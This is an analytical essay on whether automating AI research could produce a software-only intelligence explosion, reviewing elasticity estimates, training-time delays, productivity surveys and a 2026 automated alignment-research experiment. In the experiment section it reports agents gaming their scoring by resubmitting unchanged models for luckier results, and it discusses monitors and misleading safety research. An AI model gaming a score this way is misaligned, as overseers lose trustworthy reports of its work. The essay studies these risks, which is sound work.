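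The elasticity of substitution measures how easily research labour can replace compute. Above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute, but below 1, scarce compute limits progress however much labour is added. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58 when they measured compute in total operations, which would remove the bottleneck entirely. When they instead measured it by the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models, they got −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that adding researchers is useless without more large experiments.

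If the elasticity is below 1, Whitfill and Wu show that an explosion requires discoveries to become easier to find as algorithms improve. They consider this implausible, partly because human researchers could then produce an explosion without help from AI.

Neither result deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on compute for research, so they assumed that it was always a third of the compute used for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, nine times as much as final training runs. If the true ratio was different but constant, the estimates would not change, but a ratio that changed over time could badly distort the second one. The study does show that the answer depends on whether researchers need large experiments or can learn enough from small ones.

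Davidson put the chance of a large software-only explosion at 10 to 40 percent, even allowing for compute bottlenecks. By "large" he meant at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in under a year. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has given roughly even odds that a software-only explosion is feasible. The two estimates are closer than they look, because a feasible explosion could still fall short of 100,000-fold.

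### Tasks that copies can't do, and waiting for training

Until AI can do all of AI research, the parts left to people will slow progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a range of tasks that all have to be done, some of which only people can do. Making AI more efficient lets the same chips supply more AI labour, while making it more capable shrinks the human share. If choosing research directions is what holds up the work, a million more copies of a system that can't choose promising ones won't help much. By this reasoning, a company that mostly made its AI more efficient would speed up its research less than one that made it more capable. The model leaves out compute for experiments, so an intelligence explosion would require more than the conditions it gives.

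Training also takes time. The largest runs can last three months or more, and a discovery about how to train better models doesn't produce better AI researchers until a new model is ready. In the eight-month example, the company could train only two or three new models. It could shorten the runs by using some of each efficiency gain for speed. For example, Eth and Davidson suggest that a 30-fold gain could make training three times faster and the model effectively ten times larger. Developers can also improve a finished model, through further training or better tools, without starting again. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it. That seems right, but a delay of several months makes a big difference to a takeoff that is supposed to last months.

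### AI systems doing research in 2026

Most of these arguments date from before AI could do much research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes the best-documented experiment since then. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to build teams of five agents, and each team worked on one of ten faults in a small language model, such as deception, leaking private information and agreeing with whatever the user believes.

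1. Other agents first survey the published research on the fault.
2. Each of the five chooses a method and writes a short paper describing it before seeing any results.
3. A monitor checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and a separate program scores it.
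5. The agents share their results and try again, for up to 48 hours.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the faults. They had up to eight hours each, and the experimenters then implemented their ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20 percent. The agents cost about $4 an hour each, compared with $150 for a person.

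The comparison favored the agents. The people got one attempt and couldn't revise it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150, some of which will have scored well by luck. The experiment mainly shows that many competent attempts can beat one well-informed guess. Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from human ideas, and those runs did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. So human guidance at the start added nothing measurable on problems with a clear score.

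The agents needed very little compute, which supports Davidson's case. Their methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had practised on, but that increase is small compared with the gap to the leading models. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet had raised the Opus model's safety score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. This is much like what an automated laboratory would have to do when using today's model to improve its successor.

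Agents cheated in 39 of the 1,601 attempts that the experimenters checked, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. Such cheating is easy to catch when there is a score to check. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) is about research whose quality is hard to judge. Agents' unnoticed mistakes could convince their developers that a dangerous AI is safe, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. The same difficulty would affect capability research wherever good results are hard to recognise.

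AI also does a growing share of capability research. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. The share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview did better than Anthropic's human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Claude models from 2025. This may be the most significant of these figures, because choosing what to try next was supposed to be one of the hardest parts of research to automate.

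GPT-6 still failed some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* announced a test of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Agents also achieved only small gains in METR's NanoGPT study.

### How much faster research has become

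Anthropic's employees estimated in a survey that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Even if they were right, progress would speed up by less, because experiments still take compute and time. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would require a productivity boost roughly ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts both the fourfold figure and the estimate built on it. Its author guesses that making research labour five times as fast would be enough to double the pace of progress.

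These views imply very different values of q in the CES function. With a = 0.5 and q = −0.2, five times the labour makes progress 2.1 times as fast, almost exactly Redwood Research's guess. For forty times the labour to only double the speed of progress, q would have to be about −0.95, close to the most pessimistic estimates from the rest of the economy. METR later estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. That fits the weaker bottleneck (q = −0.2) better, unless productivity had risen far beyond fourfold by then. But METR's estimate was very uncertain, so it only modestly supports Davidson's view.

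Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is strong enough to keep accelerating progress without more hardware or staff. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Making training 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's score by about 6.5 points. They assume r is about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. For progress to keep accelerating, each extra point must then raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

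Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the Claude model that Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025. If productivity rose fourfold over that period, each point raised it by about 9 percent. For each point to raise it by 15 percent, productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration, though the later points were probably worth more than the earlier ones.

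The result is sensitive to r. If r were 1.9, the highest of the central estimates that Chan and colleagues use, the threshold would drop from 15 percent to about 8 percent, slightly below the estimated 9 percent. But the fourfold figure is probably too high, which makes it less likely that the laboratories have crossed the threshold. It's hard to be confident whether they have. Even if they have, progress would only keep accelerating for a while, and it might not be fast enough to count as an explosion.

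### Whether faster AI research would mean a fast takeoff

An acceleration could also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the capabilities that improve algorithms from the broader ones that people need in most other work. AI research, mathematics and programming have many problems that a computer can score automatically. AI could improve quickly at these but slowly at running a company or judging a legal dispute, where feedback is slow and people disagree about what counts as success. Takeoff, as defined here, requires AI to far surpass people in general ability, so a narrow acceleration wouldn't be enough unless it led to a better general learning method, which it might, since finding such a method is an AI research problem.

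Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in November 2026 that people and organisations will determine how quickly AI changes the world, even if AI automates much of its own research. Companies have to reorganise their work, and governments have to decide what to allow. This argument is strong about AI's effects on society but weaker about takeoff itself, because a laboratory that uses its own models for research needs few outsiders to change anything. Outsiders can still slow it down if it needs more hardware. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

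### Observations that would favour each side

*Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, a LessWrong post of January 2026, ranks possible evidence that better software alone could drive a fast takeoff. The strongest would be progress that keeps accelerating after growth in the supply of chips slows, since that would separate the effect of research labour from that of compute. Other strong evidence would be important discoveries by universities and companies with few chips, or methods developed on small models that keep working on large ones. Reports of faster coding would count for much less, because the author expects judgment about what to research to become the main constraint once coding is automated.

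Some of this evidence has begun to appear. Anthropic has competed with OpenAI while training most of its 2026 models with surprisingly little compute. This bears on whether a laboratory can make up for a lack of compute with talent, which the post describes as medium-strength evidence. The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss is weaker evidence, because the company attributes only a small part of it to automation. Faster progress alone is poor evidence of feedback. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, well before AI did a large share of the research.

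A sharp rise in AI research labour with little effect on the pace of progress would be evidence against a fast takeoff driven by software alone. OpenAI may already have seen such a rise. In July 2026 it reported that the share of its research compute used to run its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If the number and quality of its discoveries barely changed, that would suggest a bottleneck other than labour, though the share may have started so small that even a hundredfold increase didn't add much labour.

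One commenter on the LessWrong post objects that evidence from human research may be almost irrelevant. An explosion might begin only when AI can expand some mental ability that people have never been able to increase, such as inventing the right theory after very few experiments. Data about human researchers couldn't be used to predict it, and each new model's failure to start an explosion would show only that the model wasn't good enough. This is possible, but very hard to refute. The author replies that early AI researchers will probably resemble a large human workforce, so poor returns to human research should lower expectations at least for the start of a takeoff.

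A direct test would be better evidence than any of these signs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company randomly give its research teams different amounts of labour and compute, then compare how much they discover. This would be much cheaper with AI labour than with hired people. They also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.
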